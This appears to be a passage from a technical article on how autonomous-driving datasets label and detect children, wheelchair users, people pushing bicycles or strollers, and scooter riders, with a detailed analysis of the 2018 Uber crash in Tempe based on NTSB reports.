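The counts from nuScenes are possible only because its annotators labelled these groups separately. Most datasets have no label for children or wheelchair users, so their existing labels can't be used to count them. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, a team led from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, therefore relabelled more than 90,000 people in six datasets by age, sex, skin tone, means of transport and whether they were in a group.

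They used KITTI, CityPersons, EuroCity Persons, nuImages, BDD100K, which comes from American cities, and the Tsinghua-Daimler dataset, which mostly shows cyclists in Beijing. They wanted to use only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, but fewer than 75,000 people met that limit, so they lowered it to 6,000.

Five annotators labelled the images. They began in one room, looking at sample images on a shared screen. Each wrote down an answer before they compared and argued about them. The results went into written guidelines, under which annotators were to mark someone as a child only if the person was clearly recognisable as one, up to about 12 years old, and to choose "unknown" when in doubt.

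All five then labelled the same 5,400 people, so that the team could measure how well they agreed. The measure was Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For means of transport, P was 95% and κ was 0.84, which is high. For age, P was also 95%, but κ was only 0.42 because nearly everyone in the images is an adult, which made Pₑ 91%.

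The low figure for age reflects a real difficulty. Leaving aside "unknown" answers, the annotators disagreed on whether 50 people were children or adults. At the full study's rates, the shared sample would have contained only about 60 children, so there were nearly as many disputed cases as children.

The results for the groups most relevant here were as follows, as shares of all the people relabelled in each dataset:

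| Dataset | Children | Wheelchair users | Users of e-scooters and similar devices | Means of transport unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2.71% | 0 | 0 | 3.0% |
| Tsinghua-Daimler | 0.32% | 0 | 0.12% | 2.0% |
| CityPersons | 2.34% | 0.05% | 0.28% | 3.9% |
| EuroCity Persons | 1.32% | 0.09% | 0.13% | 5.9% |
| BDD100K | 0.94% | 0.08% | 0.14% | 5.6% |
| nuImages | 0.95% | 0.04% | 0.44% | 2.0% |

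At the planned sample sizes, these shares come to about 1,100 children, 200 users of small wheeled devices and 60 wheelchair users among 90,000 people. The figure for children is consistent with nuScenes, where a different group of annotators labeled slightly under 1% of the boxes for people as children.

The shares are less certain than their decimal places make them look. In every dataset where annotators found any wheelchair users, the label "unknown" was at least 40 times as common, so a few misjudged cases could double the count of wheelchair users. The 6,000-pixel minimum probably also excluded some children. A child two-thirds as tall as an adult fills less than half as much of the image at the same distance, and so falls below the minimum closer to the camera.

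Fernández Llorca and colleagues call these groups extremely under-represented. They did not count who was on the streets when the cameras passed, so the study cannot show whether wheelchair users were rarer in the datasets than on the streets. But the absolute number matters more for a detector's performance than the proportion. The 6,000 people chosen from CityPersons would include about three wheelchair users, and a test on three people can hardly distinguish a detector that misses one wheelchair user in ten from one that misses half of them.

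## A woman walking a bicycle: the 2018 Tempe crash

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

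Herzberg was on foot, so under Arizona law she was a pedestrian. The street was lit and the road was dry. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and none of them reported a fault. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian or braked for her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's recordings to work out why.

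### The last six seconds

The car was heading north in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing from the median on the car's left towards the kerb on its right. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. A decorative brick path on the median looked like a walkway, although four signs told pedestrians not to cross there.

When first detected, she was about 10 feet out from the median and 350 feet (107 metres) from the car. Judging by the lane widths, she then walked about 9 metres at roughly 1.6 metres per second, a brisk pace, before the car reached her. The bicycle was on her left, the side away from the car, so it did not hide her.

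Uber's software could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives this timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle (lidar) | Static |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the car's left |
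| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between static and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle (lidar) | Static |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown (lidar) | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

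The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had begun slowing about 1.5 seconds before the impact, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

### How the software lost her movement

Uber's software predicted where an object would go from a goal typical of its class and its tracking history, the past positions in its track. The software normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave no goal to an object labelled "other", assumed the object would stay where it was, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

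When the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's history and so had no speed or direction for it. If the new label lasted, the software began to build a new history, but it stopped using that too when the label changed again.

This happened to Herzberg almost at once. The radar had estimated her speed, but when the lidar detected an unknown object 0.4 seconds later, the software processed it as a new object with no known speed. For the next second it treated her as stationary. Then the label changed to vehicle, and within 0.3 seconds the software predicted that she would travel up the lane to the left of the car. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, and the software alternated between them for more than a second.

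The lost history does not explain everything, because she also moved towards the car's lane while her label stayed the same. The label "other" lasted one second from 5.2 seconds before impact, and "bicycle" lasted 1.1 seconds from 2.6 seconds before impact. She moved more than a metre and a half towards the lane in each period. In the first, her movement made no difference because the software treated unknown objects as static. In the second, the software had up to a second of sideways movement on record and still predicted that she would follow the left lane. The NTSB does not say how the software weighted an object's goal against its history, but here it evidently gave the goal more weight.

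At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software changed the label back to unknown. Herzberg was now partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her on the right. That might have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right, into the car's planned path, and the software dropped the plan after 0.3 seconds.

### One second without braking

By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software had labelled her a bicycle again and predicted for the first time that she would be fully in the car's path, but the car could no longer steer around her.

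Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second. Uber called this action suppression, and had introduced it because it feared that false positives would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard again and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over.

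IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the system as alerting the operator when suppression began. According to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the alert came a second later, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

After the second was up, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded the alert and began to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

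The delay made a collision harder to avoid. At 43 mph a car covers about 19 metres in a second, so a hazard that needed slightly too much braking at the start of the second would need far too much by the end, unless it had moved away or was a false alarm. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be reasonable in an experimental system prone to false alarms. It objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable.

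### The braking arithmetic

The same two limits determine how late the car could have started braking and still stopped before reaching her. At 45 mph it was travelling at 20.1 metres per second. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, it needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum deceleration. In that time it would have covered

20.1 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) ÷ 6 ≈ 25.9 metres

and slowed to

20.1 − (5 × 1.4²) ÷ 2 ≈ 15.2 metres per second.

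From there, at a constant 7 m/s², it would have needed another

15.2² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16.5 metres

to stop. The total is about 42 metres. A car at 45 mph covers that distance in 2.1 seconds, so braking had to begin about 2.1 seconds before the impact.

The next table compares this with the label changes. The distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds come from the NTSB, and the others are calculated from the recorded speeds. The last column gives the constant deceleration that would have stopped the car just short of her, ignoring the time braking takes to build up.

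| Seconds before impact | Event | Distance left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | First detection, as vehicle | 107 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Label becomes other | 100 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Label becomes vehicle | 80 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 | Vehicle label persists | 74 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2.7 | Last of the alternating labels | 52 m | 3.8 m/s² |
| 2.6 | Label becomes bicycle | 50 m | 4.0 m/s² |
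| 1.5 | Label becomes unknown | 28 m | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Label becomes bicycle, suppression begins | 22 m | 8.5 m/s² |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends | 4 m | Over 40 m/s² |

At 4.2 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped with ordinary braking. It had just travelled 20 metres in the second it spent treating Herzberg as a stationary unknown object, and it travelled another 20 or so while the labels alternated. At 2.6 seconds, it still had 50 metres left and needed 42 to stop. It passed the last point at which it could have stopped within its limits during the second or so when the software consistently classified her as a cyclist riding along the next lane.

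At 1.5 seconds before impact, the deceleration needed was still just under 7 m/s². But the jerk limit meant the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to brake that hard, and it no longer had room for that delay.

When suppression began, the car was already too close to the woman to stop within its braking limits. Without suppression, but with the same limits, it would have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39. The limits raised the impact speed more than suppression did. Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road. At that rate it needs about 21 metres to stop from 43 mph, and it had about 22 metres left when suppression began. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

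Slowing the car without stopping it could also have saved her, by giving her time to finish crossing its lane. Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking system might have slowed it enough. Uber's system switched Volvo's off whenever the car was driving itself, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, varying her speed and angle. In the simulation, its system began braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, avoided her in 17 versions and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a constant walking speed, which favours the system. But the NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, in which a standard XC90 either missed a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down significantly before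 hitting it.

### Could the car recognise a jaywalker?

Many press reports gave the simpler explanation that the car could recognise pedestrians only near crosswalks. McCausland (2019), in *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk*, quoted an NTSB document, according to which the car could not classify an object as a pedestrian "unless that object was near a crosswalk". IEEE Spectrum repeated this as fact. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn't Programmed*, wrote more loosely that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

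The mistake is understandable, because one passage in the NTSB's automation report reads much the same way. It gives the lack of a crosswalk as the reason the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and adds that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

According to an earlier passage in the same document, the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict their path from their observed speed as long as it kept detecting them as pedestrians. This rule would have been pointless if the software could label people as pedestrians only near crosswalks.

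The final report repeats the first passage in its account of the facts, but its analysis states that the system "could detect and identify pedestrians" but would not assign them jaywalking as a goal. Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019) came closer than most to this analysis, reporting that the car "couldn't anticipate the actions of jaywalkers".

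On the most consistent reading, a crosswalk affected how the software predicted a pedestrian would move, not whether it could classify someone as a pedestrian. If it had classified Herzberg as a pedestrian and kept that label, it could have used her walking speed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. It never classified her as one, so the missing goal mattered less than the headlines implied.

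The NTSB gives no technical reason why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and remarks only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. The bicycle may have contributed, since the software twice classified her as a bicycle. Darkness may have contributed too, because she becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact. The published reports don't describe Uber's training images, so it is unclear whether annotators had labelled people pushing bicycles as pedestrians, as bicyclists or not at all.

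### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car.

By then the software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and used them with the new label to predict the object's path. It could also give a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes this change as including "jaywalking as a variable".

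Uber removed the one-second suppression in stages, and the car now braked in an emergency even if it could only reduce the force of a collision. The company also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, so the car could reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. If it had braked that way starting 1.2 seconds before the impact, it would have hit Herzberg at a little over 20 mph. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on after moving its own radars to another frequency.

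Uber reported that false alarms did not increase after it removed suppression, but its cars were driving a short loop at 25 mph. At that speed the software has more time to check each hazard before it must brake, so the result is weak evidence that false alarms would not increase at 45 mph.

At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software to estimate what the changes would have done. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the impact, and predicted that she would cross in front of the car. It would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 80 metres from her. That was nearly twice the distance it needed to stop, even under the old limits.

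The result is plausible, but Uber ran the test itself on a crash its engineers already knew well, and the new software included changes beyond those Uber had described to the NTSB. The test also does not show whether keeping the tracking history would have been enough, because the software labelled her correctly and the history was never tested against a series of wrong labels.

### The Board's finding on cause

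The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB's finding of probable cause does not assign legal fault.

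An attentive operator would probably have had time to act. The car was leaving a curve when the sensors first detected Herzberg, so a careful driver might not have noticed her then. But 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was on a straight road, 243 feet from her, with nothing blocking the view. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time.

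The Board also listed three failings at Uber as contributing causes: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The Board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to operational safety. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had gone from two operators per car to one, and the operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times.

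The remaining contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

The human-factors site Visual Expert agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis but is more lenient toward the operator. It argues that some normal drivers would not have avoided the collision, and that human error should be understood as part of a larger system. The NTSB's evidence gives this view some support, because the agency describes people as very poor at monitoring automation, and Uber relied on a single operator as its main safeguard in an emergency.

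The wrong labels appear in a separate finding, not in the statement of probable cause. According to that finding, Uber did not adequately manage the risk from its system's known limits, including the system's failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path. Uber could have foreseen that risk. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and its training course prepared them for it, but the company had not designed the software to account for people crossing between junctions.

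### How much the definition mattered

There is a reasonable case for blaming the definition of a pedestrian. None of Uber's four labels was for a person pushing a bicycle, so the software had to label either the person or the bicycle. If Uber had told its annotators to label such people as pedestrians, and had collected enough examples, the detector might have labeled Herzberg a pedestrian and kept that label. Of the four, that label was the most likely to produce a correct prediction of her path.

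The timeline suggests that the definition of a pedestrian was not mostly to blame. Until 2.6 seconds before the impact, the software alternated between "vehicle" and "other". No reasonable definition makes a woman pushing a bicycle a motor vehicle, so these were detection errors, and while they lasted the car covered more than half of the distance it had when it first detected her. The first defensible label was "bicycle", and when it appeared, the car had about half a second left to begin a full stop.

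The software's handling of uncertainty did more damage. When a label changes several times in about a second, it is a sign that the detector cannot identify the object reliably. Uber's software treated each new label as certain and discarded the woman's earlier positions, which were the evidence least affected by the confusion. It also assumed that the objects it had the least information about would not move at all, which was its most specific assumption about movement. When it finally detected the danger, it delayed its response for a second in case the detection was wrong.

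Keeping the history also carries a risk. If the tracker mistakenly joins the positions of two different objects, it can calculate a movement that never happened, and the car may brake unnecessarily. The NTSB does not record why Uber chose to discard the history, though wanting to avoid such errors would be consistent with Uber's worry about false alarms. Autoware's tracker avoids losing the history in some cases, because it can switch an object between pedestrian and bicycle without restarting the track.

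A clearer definition would also have helped only the people it covered. Even if Uber had defined anyone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and trained its detector to apply that rule perfectly, the car would still have treated a man with a handcart as stationary if it labelled him "other".

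## People pushing, pulling or carrying things

A person pulling a handcart takes up more of the road than a person walking without one, and is slower to turn. The same applies in varying degrees to people with bicycles, strollers, shopping carts, suitcases or ladders. Most class schemes have a label for the person, but many have none for the object, so developers must decide whether to treat the two as one.

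### Where the person ends

*Pedestrians With Objects* (Bagwell, Das and O'Neal, 2021), a patent application from the robotaxi company Zoox, defines a "pedestrian object" as something attached to a person that changes the person's outline and moves under the person's control. Strollers, suitcases, umbrellas and large boxes qualify. A dog on a lead may not, because it chooses its own path within the length of the lead. A child counts as an object while an adult is carrying them, but perhaps not when the two are walking hand in hand.

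Other rules are cruder but easier to apply. *InfraParis* counts anything a person carries, such as a backpack, as part of the person, but excludes objects that touch the ground, such as trolleys. A wheeled suitcase therefore counts as part of its owner only while they are carrying it. Scale AI ignores everyday items such as backpacks and handbags, but uses the label "Pedestrian with Object" for someone holding a large sign or a baby.

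A child on an adult's shoulders adds height but hardly any width, so a car doesn't need to leave much extra room. However, a collision could injure two people, and labelling the child as an object leaves out the second person. If the adult puts the child down, the software has to start tracking the child separately.

### One box, two boxes or an attribute

Annotators can draw a single box around the person and the object, draw a separate box around each, or box only the person and record the object as an attribute.

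Luo draws a single box, labelled "pedestrian", around a person and the stroller they are pushing. This gives the planner their combined size. But the pedestrian class then includes much longer boxes, and a tracker that checks box sizes against limits for each class, as Autoware's does, may not match these boxes to a pedestrian's track.

The centre of the box can also jump. If a detector draws a box around a man and the two-metre handcart he is pulling in one lidar sweep, but around only the man in the next, the centre moves forward by a metre. At ten sweeps a second, this looks like movement at 10 metres per second unless the tracker smooths it out or rejects it.

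Scale AI's "Pedestrian with Object" label also puts the person and object in one box, but keeps them out of the ordinary pedestrian class. It covers scooter and skateboard riders too, so it does little to help a path predictor distinguish a parent with a stroller from a rider travelling at 20 km/h.

*Argoverse 2* (2023), a dataset from the self-driving company Argo AI, tracks strollers as separate objects, and nuScenes also has a class for them. Scale AI has a "Stroller" label too. Its annotators draw one box around the stroller and its occupant, and label the adult separately. Two Scale AI customers could receive the same scene labelled differently.

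With two boxes, the person's size and centre stay steady. But unless the boxes are linked, the tracker treats them as two unrelated objects. If the adult stops, the software may predict that the stroller will keep rolling. OpenLABEL, a labelling format from the standards body ASAM, can store relations between objects, so an annotator could record which person is pushing which stroller. The instructions published by Luo included an option to link separately boxed parts, such as a trailer and its car, but the team chose not to use it.

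Giving the object its own box also requires a class for it. *LynxScenes* (2026), a dataset for robots with wheeled legs, has classes called "Pedestrian Accessories" and "Platform Cart". *nuScenes* has one called "pushable pullable", but its benchmark does not score it. py123d's *Argoverse 2*, a guide to that dataset's labels, lists no specific class for shopping carts or luggage. A driving system without a suitable class might label a shopping cart "unknown", and Autoware's defaults give unknown objects the least room.

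*CAR* (2021) uses the attribute option, adding attributes to street images from the Cityscapes dataset. Annotators record whether a pedestrian is pushing or dragging something, carrying something (including a child) or using a vehicle. The person stays in the pedestrian class, and a developer could widen the safety margin whenever one of these attributes is present. But these yes-or-no attributes don't record an object's length, and pushing and dragging share one attribute, so the planner cannot tell whether to leave more room in front of the person or behind.

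Some schemes use both joint and separate labels. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset of people with mobility aids, labels the person pushing a wheelchair and the person in it both as a group and as two separate people. Bagwell and colleagues propose three boxes: one for the person, one for the object and one around both.

To make training data for this, annotators can draw one box around the person and another around the person and object together, and software then works out the object's box. It assumes the object lies between the person and the farthest edge of the larger box. This works for a stroller, but a ladder balanced on a shoulder sticks out on both sides of the person, and the software would mark only one side. Annotators can avoid the problem by boxing the object directly. People with such objects are rare in the data, so the training software can give the objects extra weight.

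On the road, the system keeps a score for each person. The score rises whenever the detector finds an object close to them, and once it passes a threshold, the tracker treats the two as joined. It can also smooth the object's position with a weighted average:

new estimate = α × latest observation + (1 − α) × previous estimate

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller value gives more weight to the past. The software measures the position relative to the person, so the estimate can move with them even if the detector briefly misses the stroller. The method deals with both the jumping centre and the missing link, but the patent application does not establish that Zoox's cars work this way.

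### A two-metre load crossing the road

Suppose a man walks across the road at 1.4 metres per second in front of an automated car whose path is 2 metres wide. His body is again 0.6 metres from front to back. The table shows how long he and his load occupy the car's path, counting from when the front of his body enters it.

| Load | Load or man enters path | Path clear again | Time occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
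| None | 0 s | 1.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Two-metre plank, balanced on his shoulder | 0.5 s earlier | 2.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Two-metre cart, pushed in front | 1.4 s earlier | 1.9 s | 3.3 s |
| Two-metre cart, pulled behind | 0 s | 3.3 s | 3.3 s |

If the software drew a box around only his body and timed the car to pass one second after he had cleared its path, the car would hit the cart behind him. The cart needs another 1.4 seconds to clear the path, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres in that time.

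The mistake can go unnoticed when margins are generous. The example settings for Autoware's crosswalk software leave several seconds on either side, more than enough for the plank or the cart. The mistake matters more when the car passes someone standing still. If the man waits at the kerb with his plank pointing across the lane, Autoware's default minimum keeps the car 1 metre from the box around his body. The plank takes up 0.7 metres of that, so the car will hit it if he slides it forward by more than 30 centimetres.

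Turning is also a problem, because a box around the man's body would show almost no movement while the plank swings. If he turns a quarter circle in one second to look down the road, each end of the plank moves about 1.6 metres, which is faster than he walks.

Several seconds ahead, the 0.7 metres of overhanging plank matter less than the uncertainty about where the man will be. In a test on Argoverse 2, a simple forecasting method misplaced pedestrians by an average of 1.3 metres at the end of the forecast, even when the researchers counted only the best of its six predictions. Just before the car passes the man, his position is much more certain, and leaving out the plank may be the larger error.

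A two-metre load is less unusual than it sounds, because an adult's bicycle is about 1.8 metres long.

### Rules for pushed bicycles

*MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026), a dataset of street images from Gothenburg, labels a person pushing a vehicle as two objects, a pedestrian and a vehicle. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) labels anyone with both feet on one side of a bicycle, whether pushing it or standing still, as a "person", and someone relying on the bicycle to move as a "rider".

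*SemanticKITTI* (2019), which labels lidar scans, has nearly the opposite rule. It counts anyone riding a bicycle or standing within arm's reach of one as a "bicyclist". The rule probably exists because a single scan contains too few points to separate a rider from a bicycle.

The table applies four sets of rules to the same situations. Some entries are literal readings of rules that do not mention the exact case.

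| Situation | Cordts and colleagues | Rasch and Pai | *SemanticKITTI* | Scale AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting on a bicycle at a red light | Rider | Cyclist | Bicyclist | Cyclist |
| Pushing a bicycle | Person, with a separate bicycle | Pedestrian and bicycle | Bicyclist | Pedestrian with object |
| About to swing a leg over to mount | Person | Cyclist | Bicyclist | Unclear |
| Standing beside someone else's parked bicycle | Person | Pedestrian and bicycle | Bicyclist | Pedestrian and bicycle |

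Annotators would have labelled Elaine Herzberg, the woman killed in Tempe, as a person, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or a pedestrian with an object, depending on which of these rules they followed.

For automated driving, it is best to label the person and the bicycle separately and link the two labels. The person's label then matches their walking pace and, in most places, their legal status, while the bicycle's box covers the extra length. The arm's-reach rule might be acceptable for labelling sparse scans, but a path predictor that used it could forecast that someone waiting beside a bicycle rack will ride away.

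### Getting on and off

When a cyclist dismounts, Scale AI's annotators end the cyclist's track and start a new one for a "pedestrian with object", and the nuScenes annotators presumably do the same. On the road in Tempe, Uber's software similarly stopped using an object's history after the object's label changed.

Annotators could instead give the person one identity throughout and change only the label, much as nuImages, according to Dataset Ninja, lets an attribute change while the object's category stays the same. ASAM's requirements for OpenLABEL include preserving identities over time. A sequence for someone getting off a bicycle might then look like this:

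| Moment | Person | Bicycle | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riding | Track 1, cyclist | Track 2, ridden by 1 | As a bicycle |
| Swinging a leg off | Track 1, cyclist | Track 2, ridden by 1 | As a bicycle or on foot |
| Both feet down, pushing | Track 1, pedestrian | Track 2, pushed by 1 | On foot, with the bicycle |
| Walking away | Track 1, pedestrian | Track 2, no link | On foot, with the bicycle left behind |

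The person's label changes only once, and the tracker keeps their earlier positions. A live system could avoid switching the label back and forth by waiting for several consistent detections, much as Bagwell and colleagues do before joining a person to an object.

Mounting is harder to predict because the person is about to speed up. Someone pushing a bicycle at 1.4 metres per second who gets on and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared covers 8.7 metres in the next three seconds, but a model based on a steady walking pace predicts 4.2 metres. Rasch and Pai's rule helps because it already counts anyone getting on a bicycle as a cyclist, so the software can predict the higher speed early.

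When deciding right of way, the cautious choice is to treat someone with a bicycle as a pedestrian for as long as they might still be on foot. On an English zebra crossing, drivers must give precedence to someone pushing a bicycle but not necessarily to someone riding one. A car should therefore keep treating the person as a pedestrian even after it has begun to expect a cyclist's speed, which means it needs separate labels for right of way and for predicting speed.

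### Children in strollers

An adult with a stroller usually pushes it into the road before stepping off the kerb. The child may therefore be in front of a car while the adult is still on the pavement, and a bounding box around only the adult would not include the child.

*Argoverse* (2019), the predecessor of Argoverse 2, defines a stroller as a wheeled push-cart "meant to hold a baby or toddler", so the label applies with or without a child inside. Cordts and colleagues label babies as persons but put strollers in a class that they leave out of the benchmark. Their own training runs ignored the pixels of such classes, so if a hood hides the child, the software doesn't learn from the visible stroller that a person is there. Rasch and Pai exclude strollers from the adult's box, have no stroller class, and give no rule for the child inside.

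The simplest safe requirement is to treat every stroller as occupied and give it at least the same margins as a pedestrian. A car would then sometimes brake for a stroller full of shopping, but an adult is usually holding the handle, and the car should brake for that person anyway.

### Detection results

Few published results measure how well detectors find people with strollers, carts or large loads. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025) gives average precision scores for CenterPoint, an older lidar detector, on the Argoverse 2 dataset. Average precision is high only when a detector finds most objects of a class and reports few that are not there. CenterPoint scored 46.5 out of 100 for pedestrians and 0.5 for strollers.

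CenterPoint may detect strollers that its score doesn't count, because it gets no credit for boxing a stroller correctly but labelling it a pedestrian. The score also leaves out whether it detected the adult with the stroller. Still, a planner that relied on the stroller label would hardly ever receive a correct one. CenterPoint is also too old to represent the detectors of 2026.

*FOMO-3D* (2026) improved the detection of rare classes by combining lidar with an image model trained on a much wider range of images. Replacing that model with one trained on nuImages, where rare objects are about as scarce as in nuScenes, reduced performance on rare classes. General image models may therefore also help detect strollers and carts.

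Developers can also search their recordings for more examples, but this is difficult too. *SearchAD* (2026) tests how well software retrieves images of rare objects from driving data. Scores ranged from about 4 to 31 for strollers and from about 2 to 5 for skateboards, where higher is better.

Rasch and Pai describe errors involving pushed bicycles and pulled suitcases but do not count them. One of their detectors correctly found pedestrians pushing bicycles but sometimes reported an extra cyclist in the same place. Their two best detectors sometimes included a pulled suitcase in the pedestrian's box. This was an error under the labelling rules, although a car passing close behind the pedestrian would need to leave room for the suitcase too.

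## Riders of scooters, skateboards and other small devices

Someone wheeling an electric scooter across a road moves like any other pedestrian. If they step on and press the throttle, their outline hardly changes, but a few seconds later they may be travelling as fast as a cyclist. Kick scooters, skateboards and hoverboards cause similar difficulties. Their riders stand upright, and from a distance only a small object close to the ground distinguishes them from people on foot.

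### Speed and distance

An electric scooter's speed depends on the country and the machine. Italy limits electric scooters to 20 km/h and Austria to 25 km/h (Kegalle, Hettiachchi and colleagues, 2025, *Watch Out! E-scooter Coming Through!*). Some riders reach 45 km/h (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022, *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments*).

Kegalle and colleagues also measured how fast people ride. Volunteers rode rented scooters along a set route in Melbourne, where scooters could go no faster than 20 km/h. The team obtained usable speed records for 19 volunteers.

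| | Speed | Distance in 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 5 km/h (1.4 m/s) | 4 m |
| Melbourne riders on a path shared with pedestrians, average | 16.7 km/h | 14 m |
| Melbourne riders in a cycle lane, average | 18.1 km/h | 15 m |
| Scooter at the Austrian limit | 25 km/h | 21 m |
| Scooter at 45 km/h | 45 km/h | 38 m |

The Melbourne average speeds exclude time spent standing still. Riders were only about 1.4 km/h slower on the shared path than in the cycle lane, so a driving system cannot treat a scooter as slow just because it is among people on foot.

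### What a walking model does to the car's decision

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 50 km/h, 40 metres from a crossing. A man riding a scooter at 25 km/h comes into view from behind a hedge, 20 metres from where his path meets the car's. If neither slows down, both will reach that point in 2.9 seconds.

If the software labels him a pedestrian and uses a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, it predicts that he will reach the meeting point in 14.3 seconds. That is more than 11 seconds after the car, which exceeds the 4 seconds in Autoware's example margins, so the car drives on. The table shows how hard the car must brake to stop before the meeting point, depending on when the software corrects its estimate of his speed.

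| Time until correction | Distance left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 2.4 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 33 m | 2.9 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 26 m | 3.7 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 19 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 12 m | 7.9 m/s² |

The software can correct its speed estimate quickly if it relies on its measurements. In half a second the scooter moves 3.5 metres and a walker only 0.7, a difference that is easy to detect even if each measured position is wrong by 20 centimetres. A tracker that calculates speed from successive positions would therefore detect the error while the car could still stop gently. The error lasts longer if the system gives the typical behaviour of a class more weight than the measurements, as Uber's evidently did in Tempe. It may also last longer if the system has only a camera to judge the distance of an approaching rider.

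A walking model also underestimates the distance these riders need to stop. A walker can stop within a step, so software can reasonably predict that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb. A rider who brakes at 3 m/s² from 25 km/h needs 8 metres to stop. Kegalle and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that e-scooters need longer braking distances than bicycles.

Mistaking a pedestrian for a scooter rider can also be dangerous. Gilroy and colleagues warn that confusion in either direction could trigger erratic swerving or needless emergency braking, which risks a collision from behind. They did not test this on a vehicle, but a car that assigned a walker a speed of 25 km/h would often brake for someone who was still several seconds from the road.

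### Early e-scooter detectors

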